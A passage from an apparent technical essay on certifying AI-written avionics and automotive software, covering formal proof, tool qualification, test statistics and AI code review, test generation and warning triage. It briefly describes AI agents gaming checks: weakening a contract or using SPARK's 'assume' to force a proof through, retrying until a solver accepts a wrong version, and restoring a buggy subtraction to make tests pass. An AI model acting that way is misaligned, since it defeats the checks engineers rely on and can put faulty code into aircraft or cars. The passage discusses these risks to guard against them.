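                 .. Integer (Y) + Integer (D) =>
       Limit'Result = U);
```

`Integer` converts each value to 32 bits, so the sums in the contract cannot overflow. For any *u* and *y*, exactly one of the three cases applies, and it allows exactly one output. This would not always hold if *d* could be negative. With *d* at −100 and *u* equal to *y*, the first two cases would both apply and require different outputs.

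The contract is about as long as the function and has the same three branches, but it does the comparison in numbers wide enough to hold the true difference. An author who believed the comparison belonged in 16 bits could still make the same mistake in both.

### From requirement to executable

Several steps connect a proof about this function to the software that runs on the aircraft, and the project has to trust some of them much more than others.

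| Link | Produced by | What a Level A project needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Engineers | Review |
| Formal specification | Engineers or a model | Independent review against the requirement |
| Code and internal annotations | Coding agent | No trust, for the properties proved |
| Proof obligations | Obligation generator | Qualification at TQL-5 or TQL-4 |
| Verdict on each obligation | Solver or proof kernel | Qualification at TQL-5 or TQL-4 |
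| Machine code | Compiler | Analysis and tests of the output, or qualification at TQL-1 |
| Program running in the aircraft | Target computer | Tests on the hardware |

Whoever reviews the specification has to notice that a motionless actuator would satisfy the weak postcondition. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010), written by members of the group drafting the aviation rules on formal proof, says that reviewers must show that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal requirement. This may be difficult if the two are far apart in meaning. A model can draft the contract, but the draft is unqualified output, and the project has to stop the agent from weakening it later to make a proof succeed.

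The agent can also write annotations inside the code. A function with a loop usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. The prover has to prove each invariant before using it, so a wrong one causes a failed proof rather than a false success. SPARK also has an "assume" instruction, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof. A project has to forbid the agent from using this instruction or review every use.

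Next, a tool turns the code and contract into proof obligations. In SPARK this tool is GNATprove. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) describes how it checks that the program is legal SPARK, analyses the flow of data, then generates obligations and passes them to automatic provers. If the agent stores *u* − *y* in a 16-bit variable, one obligation is that *u* − *y* always lies between −32,768 and 32,767. That is false, so the proof fails. If the agent switches to a 32-bit variable, the obligations become provable. On the first branch, for example, the prover has to show that *y* + *d* fits in 16 bits. For every input that reaches this branch, *u* − *y* is greater than *d*, so *y* + *d* is less than *u*, which fits in 16 bits.

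If GNATprove had left out the overflow obligation, the solvers would have had nothing to reject. GNATprove's obligation generator is therefore as much a part of the trusted checker as the solvers are.

The compiler runs after the proof and could introduce errors, so the project has to show that what it proved about the source code also holds for the machine code. The aviation rules call this property preservation. One way to show it is to qualify the compiler, but Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, say this is rare because of the effort it takes. CompCert is an exception. Its developers proved that the machine code it generates behaves as the source code says it should, and Aerospace Innovations' *Successful Qualification of CompCert for the Multi Function Computer* reports that it was qualified for avionics on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners.

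Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests an argument for SPARK that takes less work. SPARK contracts can also run as ordinary code, so the project runs its integration tests once with the contracts switched on and once with them off. If the compiler had mistranslated a proved function, the function's contract would very probably have failed in the first run. If the outputs of the two runs match, compiling the contracts probably did not change the rest of the code. The argument depends on the tests exercising whatever the compiler got wrong, and proof was supposed to remove that dependence on tests.

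A proof about the machine code itself doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. No one will read 180 million lines of proof, so confidence in the result has to come from the checker and from the statements that Claude proved.

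### Why a small kernel is easier to trust than a solver

Most program verifiers pass the statements they need to prove to an automatic solver, which checks whether any values could make each statement false. If the solver reports that such values exist, it can usually supply them for an engineer to try. If it reports that none exist, it may give the engineer nothing to check. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* documentation describes the same imbalance in model checkers, which explore a system's possible behaviours. Most of them give an example when a check fails but no evidence when it succeeds, even though a safety case relies on the successful result.

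Solvers are also large. They combine many algorithms with rules of thumb about which to try first, and a mistake in any of them could make the solver report a false statement as proved. In *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, Tinelli (2015), whose research group develops such tools, calls them complex and therefore error-prone, and adds that they often depend on other people's tools. A rare mistake matters more when the author is an AI agent, because the agent may submit thousands of attempts and keep whichever one the solver accepts.

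A proof kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks finished proofs against a fixed list of logical rules. In Rocq, for example, a person or an agent can use any method to search for a proof, but the result has to be a complete proof object, and the kernel checks every step of it. A mistake in the search then produces an object that the kernel rejects. Kernels can be very short. The one in HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant, is about 400 lines of code.

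This also makes a kernel easier to qualify. Engineers can review its logical rules much as they review a conventional code generator's translation rules, while a solver's rules of thumb are hard to state as requirements. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, 2017) reports two case studies with the Kind 2 model checker. In one, the researchers produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. In the other, Kind 2 issued a certificate with each result and a qualified proof checker verified the certificate, so Kind 2 needed no qualification. They found the second approach feasible.

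If a kernel checks the proofs, a project no longer has to trust the solver, but it still has to trust the tool that produces the formulas to be proved. In the work by Tu and colleagues, Frama-C derives these formulas, called proof obligations, from C code, and Rocq checks the proofs. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formula it received, but it has no access to the C program, so it cannot detect a formula that describes the program wrongly. Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt studied this wider problem for NASA, including ways to reduce the risk when a project chains several formal tools together.

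### What DO-333 allows a proof to replace

DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. In the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a project can use proof in place of reviews and other analyses of requirements, design and source code under three conditions. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the project must justify that the method is sound, and it must describe and justify every assumption. For the rate limiter, one assumption is that *d* is never negative. If the calling code is also in SPARK, GNATprove requires a proof of this at each call. If *d* comes from a configuration file, the project must justify the assumption another way.

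Proof can also replace tests that the executable complies with its low-level requirements, provided the project shows property preservation. This is the valuable credit, because writing those tests takes so much work. But coverage measurements mean nothing for a proof, which doesn't run the code. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot set out:

- **Cover:** the project proves each requirement for all inputs and verifies the assumptions behind the proof.
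- **Complete:** the requirements specify an output for every input condition. The three cases of the rate-limiter contract do this for every *d* that isn't negative.
- **Dataflow:** outputs depend only on the inputs they should. The rate limiter must not read some other variable left over from the previous step.
- **Extraneous:** reviewers look for code that no requirement calls for, including code that can never run.

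The last of these remains manual work, and language models make it more important, given their habit of adding functions that nobody requested.

Proof cannot replace all testing. Brown and colleagues expected tests to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying the executable, because a proof about source code establishes little about timing or hardware behavior. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that using proof does not change the existing objectives for the executable but adds one, FM-10, for the use of formal methods.

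Aircraft makers were using proof this way before DO-333 existed. Airbus replaced some unit tests with "unit proof" on parts of the critical software for the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers wrote the low-level requirements as contracts, and a tool proved that each C function met them. Moy and Ledinot, writing with Airbus staff, report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because a proof is easy to repeat after a change.

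Dassault's trial on Falcon business jets is closer to the AI case, because a conventional code generator produced the C from diagrams. Static analysers proved a few hundred robustness properties, about 85% of them by one largely automatic technique. But Dassault relied on the generator's qualification for the dataflow activity, so the generator's reliability still mattered. A project using an unqualified language model would also have to prove the dataflow, which SPARK's tools can do.

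Wider adoption has been slow. In February 2017, five years after DO-333 appeared, Moy wrote that no avionics project had yet acknowledged using it, and attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it.

### Requirements that resist formal statement

Many requirements have no obvious formula. For example, a warning must be clear to the pilot, a car must brake smoothly, and a camera system must recognise a pedestrian. Even Airbus wrote only its low-level requirements formally and still tested against the high-level ones.

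Supporters can reply that the requirements that matter here are the low-level ones, which DO-178C already expects to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Requirements that precise can usually be formalised. Some useful properties, such as the absence of overflow and division by zero, need no project-specific specification. DO-333 also allows a project to prove the properties it can state formally and verify the rest in the ordinary way.

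This reply works, but it narrows the claim. The model's reliability stops mattering only for the properties that the project has stated and proved. For everything else, its code is still unqualified output that the project has to verify in full. How much work the checker saves depends on how much of the software's behaviour people can specify, and how much effort that takes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifying and modelling the system.

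### Verifiers that are unqualified or keep changing

The other practical objection is that many of the best verifiers are research tools. The university groups that develop them add features constantly, and few have a reason to write qualification documents. The model checker *ESBMC* has won 43 awards in verification and testing competitions, yet a survey of its development, co-written by its lead developer, lists compliance with safety standards as an open challenge.

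SPARK already has qualification kits, and *ASTERIOS Checker* (2020) describes an avionics certification strategy built around an automated verification tool. TQL-5 requires no evidence of how a tool was developed, so a user can in principle qualify an academic tool by defining what it must do and testing it in the project's environment. Such tests are weak evidence of soundness, though, because a verifier can pass every test and still accept a false statement elsewhere. DO-333's separate requirement to justify soundness is therefore harder for a research tool to meet than TQL-5.

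With certificates, if a small, stable kernel checks every result, the project can freeze and qualify the kernel while the solver and the language model change as often as their developers wish. The obligation generator must also stay fixed, and somebody has to build and qualify one for each new language. Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors, is at this stage. AdaCore and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University announced in November 2026 that they would work together on Verus, a verifier for Rust, for use in high-integrity systems (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*).

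## The view that a fixed and tested AI model can itself be qualified

A checker covers only formally specified behaviour. A project that wants to stop reviewing the rest of its AI-written code has to qualify the model that wrote it. Some safety engineers think this could work for a model that never changes and is used for one narrow task.

Validas, a company that sells tool qualification services, says that projects can apply ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to AI tools and agents without changing the standards. It also argues that having people review all the code to avoid qualification can cost more than qualifying the tool.

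### The strongest case

Tool qualification requires evidence that a tool works in a stated use, not an explanation of its internals. Many engineers already rely on commercial compilers whose source code they have never seen, because those compilers have passed large test suites.

Suppose a supplier takes a language model, fixes its parameters and settings, and sells it for one job. An engineer fills in a form with a signal's data type, its range, the largest step allowed and a sentence on any special behaviour. The model returns a C function that limits the signal, like the rate limiter in the earlier examples. The supplier tests the model on thousands of completed forms and finds no incorrect functions. Supporters can fairly ask why an assessor should accept such results for a conventional generator but reject them for this one.

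Even if an assessor agreed, a learned code generator whose output goes unchecked could not use the lightest aviation tool qualification level. Such a generator always falls under criterion 1, where the lowest level is TQL-4, for Level D software. In cars, the easiest target would be a function at automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A, the least demanding level on a scale from A to D.

### The four methods for cars

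A project selects one or more of ISO 26262's four qualification methods, according to a presentation by TÜV SÜD, a German certification company.

Iskande explains in *ISO 26262 Essentials* that confidence from use requires a record of the tool doing the same job in comparable conditions. The user could supply this evidence. For example, a company that has spent two years verifying every function a model wrote and logging each fault has the right kind of record. The model's developer may have millions of customers, but most of them use it for other things. A record also applies only to the version that was used, so if the developer retires a model within a year, users have little time to collect one.

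An assessor evaluates the development process by comparing it with a recognised standard. Only the model's developer has the necessary records, such as where the training data came from and how the developer controlled changes. A supplier that downloads an open model and trains it further on limiter functions can document only that further training. Assessors do examine AI development processes. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, covering management processes at the carmaker Dongfeng. But that standard concerns AI inside the vehicle, and ISO (2024) states that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Process evidence would also prove less about a model than about a hand-written tool, because reviewers can't trace a requirement through training to the parameters that implement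 it.

Validation gives the supplier the best chance of qualifying the model. Iskande describes it as evidence that the tool errors identified in the assessment either do not occur or will be detected. The vendor or the user can build the test suite, but it is hard to know which errors are possible. With a conventional generator, engineers can go through the translation rules and ask how each might go wrong. Some malfunctions are also easy to notice. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, gives the example of a faulty code generator whose output would very likely fail to compile, whereas the faulty rate limiter compiled and passed three sensible tests.

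Only the model's developer could show that the model was developed to a safety standard. TÜV SÜD notes that no safety standard fully fits software tools, so the developer would choose a relevant subset of one. The developer could write the software that runs the model to meet that subset, but showing that the model's parameters meet it would be much harder. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reports that nobody he knows on the team revising IEC 61508 sees any way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements. He was writing about networks inside safety systems, but a tool qualified by this method would have to meet the same kind of requirements.

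ISO 26262 favours these last two methods for the most critical functions. If a learned generator for braking software cannot be developed to a standard, it would have to rely almost entirely on validation. ISO 26262 permits this, so the case for qualifying it would depend on how good the tests are.

### The DO-330 demands

Aviation is less flexible, because DO-330 sets objectives for each level instead of offering a choice of methods.

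| Demand | What somebody could supply | What nobody could readily supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tool operational requirements | The user defines the form, the permitted outputs and the operating environment | A testable rule for requirements written in free prose |
| Tool life-cycle data | The supplier provides plans, settings, an exact copy of the model and a log of known problems | A design that explains why the parameters have their values |
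| Verification of the tool | The supplier and user test it on valid and invalid forms | A review that traces the parameters to requirements |

A narrow task lets engineers write operational requirements they can test, such as "For a 16-bit signal, the function shall return the required output for every *u*, *y* and non-negative *d*." A broad requirement such as "The tool shall correctly implement any requirement written in English" only restates the project's goal, without giving engineers a specific behavior to test.

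The life-cycle data required depends heavily on the tool qualification level. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* compares DO-330's life cycle for tools with the one DO-178C requires for flight software, and argues that nobody can build quality into a product after developing it. That counts against a general-purpose model whose developer did not have avionics in mind. But TQL-4 is less demanding. The required description of the architecture could cover the form, the prompt, the model and a filter on the output, and an authority might accept that for Level D software.

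Qualification is much harder at TQL-1. One difficulty is structural coverage, which testers at this level must also measure on the tool's own code. The software that runs a language model is a fairly short program that multiplies large tables of numbers, and a single prompt can execute most of it. Testers could quickly reach high coverage and learn almost nothing about the parameters, which determine what the model writes.

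### How many tests would be enough

Suppose the model gets a fraction *p* of forms wrong, and each trial is independent. The chance that it gets *n* forms right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the supplier would have had a greater than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

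| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected faulty functions in 2,000, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% | 0.05 |

A model that has passed 300 trials may have a true failure rate far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%. At 1%, a project with 2,000 generated functions would have 20 faulty ones on average, and its chance of having none is about one in 500 million. Even at 0.01%, there is an 18% chance of at least one faulty function. Showing that this chance is no more than 5% would take about 120,000 trials without a failure.

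A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the supplier retrains the model to remove the fault, it can't keep the other results, because retraining produces a different model.

Somebody also has to judge every trial correctly. If reviewers miss a fifth of the faulty functions, the bound rises by a quarter. If each judgement takes an hour, 30,000 trials take about 18 person-years, fifteen times as long as reviewing the project's own 2,000 functions. Testing on this scale makes sense only if many projects share the results. An automatic judge would reduce the work, but a project that had one could run it directly on its own functions and would not need to qualify the model.

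The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 functions handle values near the ends of their range, and the model gets 30% of those wrong and everything else right. That makes 30 faulty functions, a rate of 1.5%. A suite of 30,000 forms that left out extreme values could produce no failures and suggest a rate below 0.01%. A suite of only 300 forms, drawn at random from real work, would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one failure.

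Test cases can also easily fail to be independent. If the supplier makes 30,000 forms by changing the numbers in 50 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. The sentence of free text on the form is a particular risk, because small changes in a prompt's wording can substantially change a model's output. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem prompt brittleness.

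Public coding benchmarks are a poor substitute for a purpose-built suite. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) compares models partly by their scores on McEval, which has 16,000 test cases in 40 programming languages. That averages 400 per language, so even a perfect C++ score would only support an upper bound of about 0.75% on the model's failure rate for general C++ programming tasks. A public benchmark may also have been in a model's training data.

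This largely answers the supporters' question about conventional generators. Testers can read a conventional generator's rules and choose tests for each one, so they need far fewer trials and have reason to expect the same behaviour in untested cases that fall between the tested ones. They have to rely on sampling to test a learned generator. Neither DO-330 nor the tool clause of ISO 26262 sets a maximum failure rate for a tool, so the supplier wouldn't know in advance how many trials an assessor would want.

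### Restricting the task further

The supplier could learn more from each trial by giving the model less freedom. Otten and colleagues grade engineering uses of language models by how independently the model acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. They rate writing control logic without human review as high risk. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) uses the same two factors and adds the observability of the model's output. Both schemes suggest reducing the model's independence, though neither is a qualification method.

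For the limiter form, the supplier could have the model choose one of 20 functions that engineers had already verified and fill in the numbers, instead of writing code. The model could still pick the wrong function or enter a wrong number, but it could not introduce an overflow into the code. A test suite could include hundreds of forms for each function.

However, a job this narrow hardly needs a language model. Without the sentence of free text, an ordinary program could read the form and select the function by fixed rules. The project needs the model only to interpret that sentence, and that interpretation is the hardest part to test.

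Guo describes another kind of restriction, for tools that train AI models. The project changes how it uses the tool so that later checks catch more of its errors, until the tool's rating falls to TCL1 and it no longer needs qualification. For a code generator, this means keeping the reviews and tests, so the project loses the saving it wanted.

### Qualifying the whole pipeline

Some proposals treat the model, its prompt template and the checks on its output as one tool. *AI in Safety-Critical Engineering*, by the engineering consultancy LHP, recommends classifying the AI workflow as a tool under ISO 26262. *Generating Automotive Code* describes a pipeline that could fit this approach. Engineers specify the preconditions and postconditions mathematically, a model writes the code, and static analysis and formal verification follow. In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical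 and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025), a co-founder of Validas, describes a more automated toolchain. AI tools design, write, test and review the software, conventional checks validate their work, and people rarely intervene. He calls the concept primarily theoretical.

If the model in a hypothetical pipeline gets 5% of functions wrong, about 100 of every 2,000 functions will be faulty. If the pipeline's checks catch 99% of those, about one gets through. But the project needs evidence that the checks catch 99%. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have to catch about 300 faulty functions without missing one, and the model would have to write about 6,000 functions to produce that many.

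Retries can undo some of the gain. Suppose an agent can't write a particular function correctly, and each wrong attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing the checks. After 50 attempts, the chance that a wrong version has passed is about 40%. A qualified pipeline would therefore need a limit on attempts, and would have to be tested with that same limit.

Qualifying the pipeline is most useful when the checks are good but incomplete. If the checks are sound for every property that matters, the project can qualify them alone and ignore the model. With weak checks, the project again relies on the model and faces all the problems of testing it.

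### Using AI to write a conventional generator

A more promising option is to have a coding agent write an ordinary code generator. Engineers qualify that generator, and the project then uses it to generate code without the model. Eskube's *Internal Brainstorm*, a set of working notes, also distinguishes tools built with AI that give deterministic outputs from tools that run AI each time someone uses them, and predicts much stricter requirements for the second kind.

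For the rate limiter, the generator might have a rule to compute the difference in a type twice as wide as the signal. Reviewers would check that rule once, whether the generator produced 20 limiters or 2,000. A wrong rule would affect every limiter that used it, but for that reason a few well-chosen tests would probably expose it. Engineers could also read the rule and correct it, which they can't do with a model's parameters.

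The generator still needs full qualification, which is expensive at TQL-1. The agent can draft the generator's requirements, code and tests, but people have to verify those drafts. The approach also works only when the input has an exact meaning, so it can't replace a programmer who interprets prose. Its main benefit may be to make small, specialised generators affordable for projects that couldn't have justified writing them by hand.

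### Attempts so far

As of early December 2026, there is no known public record of an assessor or authority qualifying a learned code generator. Projects don't have to publish their qualifications, so an unpublished one may exist.

LHP comes closest to claiming that it has qualified an AI model. It says it qualifies AI workflows at a programme's highest applicable tool confidence level (TCL) and has applied its method to code-generation assistants, but it names no customer and shows no certificate or test results. Validas gives a worked example of qualification, but for a program that calculates an AI model's accuracy from counts of right and wrong answers. That program applies a fixed formula, and testers can list the awkward cases, such as a count of zero.

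Certificates are much easier to find for conventional tools than for AI tools. In August 2026, Qt Group's *A Path Towards Audit Readiness* announced a TÜV certificate for the test coverage tool Coco, for use up to ASIL D. Qt says that current generative models "cannot meet this bar" for verification tools, but it also sells an analyser that it advertises as free of AI.

In *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk to safety engineers in June, Charrier (2026) asked whether anyone could estimate how often an AI tool would miss an error or raise a false alarm. Charrier works for Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft and other critical equipment. He concluded that projects need a human in the loop "until the qualification standard is updated", which leaves open what a revised standard might allow.

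## AI tools that review code, write tests and sort warnings

Learned tools could receive certification credit sooner for verifying code than for generating it. A model that only reviews code can miss a defect but cannot introduce one. In aviation, this puts it under criterion 3 at TQL-5, so the project does not have to show how the model's developer built it.

The purpose of the rules gives this position some support. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. The tools had to be at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes a similar requirement from DO-178C, that a tool must provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes it replaces. Human reviewers also miss defects, so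 on this reading a model would only have to match them.

### Adding findings and removing work

TQL-5 is enough only if the project claims credit for the model's review alone. If a Level A or B project also skips its robustness tests because the review found no problems, criterion 2 applies, and the model's supplier may not be able to provide the data needed for TQL-4. If the supplier can't, Pothon says the project can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 but claim credit only for verifying the item the tool examined. The project then has to run the robustness tests.

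A useful practical test is whether anyone skips work because of the tool. In an additive use, engineers do all their usual work and the tool gives them extra findings. No objective depends on the tool, so it needs no qualification. If it misses a defect, the project is no worse off than without it, provided that engineers still look as hard. In a subtractive use, somebody skips a review, a test or a warning because of the tool's result, so a defect the tool misses may reach the product.

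### Code review

An AI reviewer takes a code change, usually with access to the surrounding code, and returns a list of comments. It can miss a defect or raise a false alarm. Researchers measure misses by running the tool on past changes that introduced a known bug and checking whether its comments identify that bug.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 changes to open-source Python projects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini to write a review and then criticise and revise it, found about a third of the known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged this tool by its comments would think well of it without knowing how many defects it had missed.

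Newer models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 identified the known bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. The two benchmarks agree better than their headline figures suggest. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the defects in the first and 33.4% of the comparable defects in the second, which were those that human reviewers had let through.

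Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers alone caught 50% of the bugs in their benchmark. That figure follows from taking half the bugs from human review comments and half from problems reported after the change had gone in. A different mix would have given a different human score, and neither half includes bugs that nobody has found yet. The benchmark also reflects ordinary open-source review, which is less formal than a DO-178C review. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers have passed the "at least equivalent" test.

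The results make a much better case for using AI in addition to human reviewers. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Adding its findings to theirs raises the share of bugs found from 50% to 82.1%.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. In the rate limiter, for example, a reviewer can see the overflow by reading the function, but has to read the calling code to learn whether *d* can be negative. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and rarely ran the code. Some accepted a misleading comment or description of the change.

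Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied that last weakness. They gave eleven model configurations pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, with notes from a static analyser, some of them false. A false assurance that a missing check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. A false alarm that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models often searched for the check and found it. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Having the model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant. A coding agent that writes "the difference always fits in 16 bits" above the rate limiter gives the AI reviewer the same kind of assurance.

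False alarms are harder to measure than misses. Every change in these two benchmarks contains a known bug, so neither shows how often a tool complains about correct code. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and those that didn't match the known bug may still have identified real faults. Pereira and colleagues count sensible style suggestions as useful, so Gemini's 78.0% doesn't mean the other 22% were false alarms. The benchmark's first version, *CR-Bench* (2026), describes a trade-off in which cautious agents miss serious defects and thorough ones produce too much noise. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, not decide which changes a project accepts.

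Noise can make an AI tool less useful even when it only supplements existing checks. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor issues. The developers found more of those, but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

### Test generation

A test-writing tool produces inputs and expected results from the code, the requirement or both. Pothon's example of a criterion 3 tool is a program that turns test cases into test procedures, with credit limited to the objective that the procedures are correct. A language model usually also chooses the test cases and expected results, so people have to review those or the project has to claim more credit.

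Models write many useless tests, so developers filter them automatically. Meta's TestGen-LLM (2024) kept a test only if it compiled, passed on every run and increased code coverage. Its successor, ACH, instead targeted mutants, which are copies of the program that each contain a small deliberate fault. A test kills a mutant if the test fails when run on that copy. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the fraction of mutants that the tests kill.

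For the rate limiter, the mutation score is more informative than coverage. The three everyday tests in the earlier table all start from *y* = 0 and reach 100% coverage, but a mutant that computes *u* + *y* instead of *u* − *y* passes all three, because adding zero gives the same answer as subtracting it. Tests that start from *y* = 1,000, with *d* at 100 and requests of 1,050, 1,500 and 500, kill every mutant that swaps one arithmetic or comparison operator for another, except two that behave exactly like the original. These tests still miss the overflow in the original function, because the mutation score measures whether tests detect changes to the code, not whether the code is correct.

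The filter can even discard the test that would have found the overflow. In the earlier example, a test that expects the correct result, −29,900, fails on the faulty function, so the filter discards it. A test that expects the wrong result, −30,100, passes every time. If it is also the first test to reach its branch, it adds coverage, and the filter keeps it.

That test now has a false oracle, so it will fail once somebody corrects the function. A coding agent told to make all the tests pass might then restore the 16-bit subtraction. A test-writing tool can therefore indirectly introduce an error into the product, even though DO-178C's criteria treat it as a tool that can only miss one.

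*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites evidence that a language model shown faulty code tends to base a test's expected results on what the code does instead of what it should do. The researchers therefore had the model write the expected results from the plain-language specification. Most evaluations assume that the code is correct, so few consider this problem, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026). DO-178C already requires tests based on requirements, so a project can give the model the requirement and withhold the code.

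A vague expected result is a separate problem. A test might check only that the rate limiter's output is within *d* of *y*, which −30,100 satisfies. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that coverage and ordinary mutation scores can both rate such tests as adequate. It proposes a measure called oracle strength, which changes the value a test is supposed to check and records whether the test fails. This measure would expose the vague test, but it would give full marks to the test that expects exactly −30,100.

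Meta's researchers have since moved away from tests that must pass. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes hardening tests, which pass now and guard against later changes, from catching tests, which are meant to fail on a faulty change before it goes into use. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that catching tests have stopped severe bugs. When a test fails, automatic assessors, some of them language models, discard the failure if it looks like a false alarm, which cut the engineers' review load by 70%. For the remaining failures, an engineer only has to say whether the change in behaviour was intended. Generating the tests is an additive use, but the assessors remove findings before anyone sees them.

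Models can also look for gaps in tests that people have written. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gave a model a problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked for a faulty version that would still pass. On two sets of small programming problems, a larger test suite confirmed that 87.7% and 79.1% of these versions were really faulty. Given a correct 32-bit rate limiter and the three everyday tests, a model might well propose the 16-bit version. An engineer would then know which test to add, and would lose only a little time rejecting an unhelpful suggestion.

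### Warning triage

Static analysers produce many false warnings. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each one. A triage tool takes a warning and the relevant code, and either keeps or dismisses the warning. Dismissal is the riskier decision because it is right only if no input triggers the bug, whereas one failing input is enough to confirm a bug.

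| Method | Real defects dismissed | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best hybrid method at Tencent, four models | 12–25% of 105 | 94–98% of 328 |
| Codex agent, GPT-5.5 | 45% of 40 | 78% of 160 |
| Codex agent, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 27.5% of 40 | 77% of 160 |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 35% of 40 | 79% of 160 |
| EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 40 | 64% of 160 |

The first row comes from Du and colleagues, who combined language models with static analysis. They describe the recall as high, which is reasonable for advertising software. The other rows come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used warnings about Android device drivers. Risk also varies with the type of defect. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) found that agents were much more likely to suppress real vulnerabilities when judging them required specialist knowledge or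 an understanding of security policy.

One of the driver bugs is easy to dismiss because the code has a check that seems to make it safe. The code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value to limit a loop that writes to a 16-element array. But the value is a 64-bit integer, and a large negative number passes the check and can become 17 or more when the program shortens it to 32 bits. An earlier AI filter and a manual review had both overlooked this bug.

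In EVIDENT, built by Li and colleagues, the language model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up the code around the warning. Automatic checks require the harness to allow the full range of each numeric input and to reach the suspect line by the reported route. Frama-C's Eva, a conventional analyser, then checks whether the error can occur, and EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva rules the error out. When the researchers let the model choose the input ranges and dropped the automatic checks, the system dismissed nine real bugs. When they kept those checks but let the model make the final decision, the system dismissed four.

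A project could try to qualify Eva and the checks and leave the model unqualified, much as with the proof checkers described earlier. However, the checks catch common mistakes in a harness but do not prove that it preserves every way the original program can fail. None of the 40 bugs was dismissed, but by the 3/*n* rule the true dismissal rate could still be about 7%.

Triage also affects the analyser's own qualification. Suppose a project has qualified an analyser to report every possible integer overflow. The credit depends on engineers dealing with every warning. If a learned triage tool hides some warnings, the analyser's qualification no longer covers what engineers see, because they see the combined output of two tools and the project has qualified only one. The triage tool replaces the engineers' judgement of the hidden warnings, so it falls under criterion 3 at least, and under criterion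 2 if the project also uses a clean list to justify dropping tests.

Qt avoids this by keeping AI out of its analyser and using it only to explain findings, suggest fixes and set priorities. Qt says such assistants fall outside tool qualification. That is fair for setting priorities if engineers review every finding. If they run out of time, the findings ranked lowest go unreviewed, just as if the AI had dismissed them.

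### An example with 2,000 warnings
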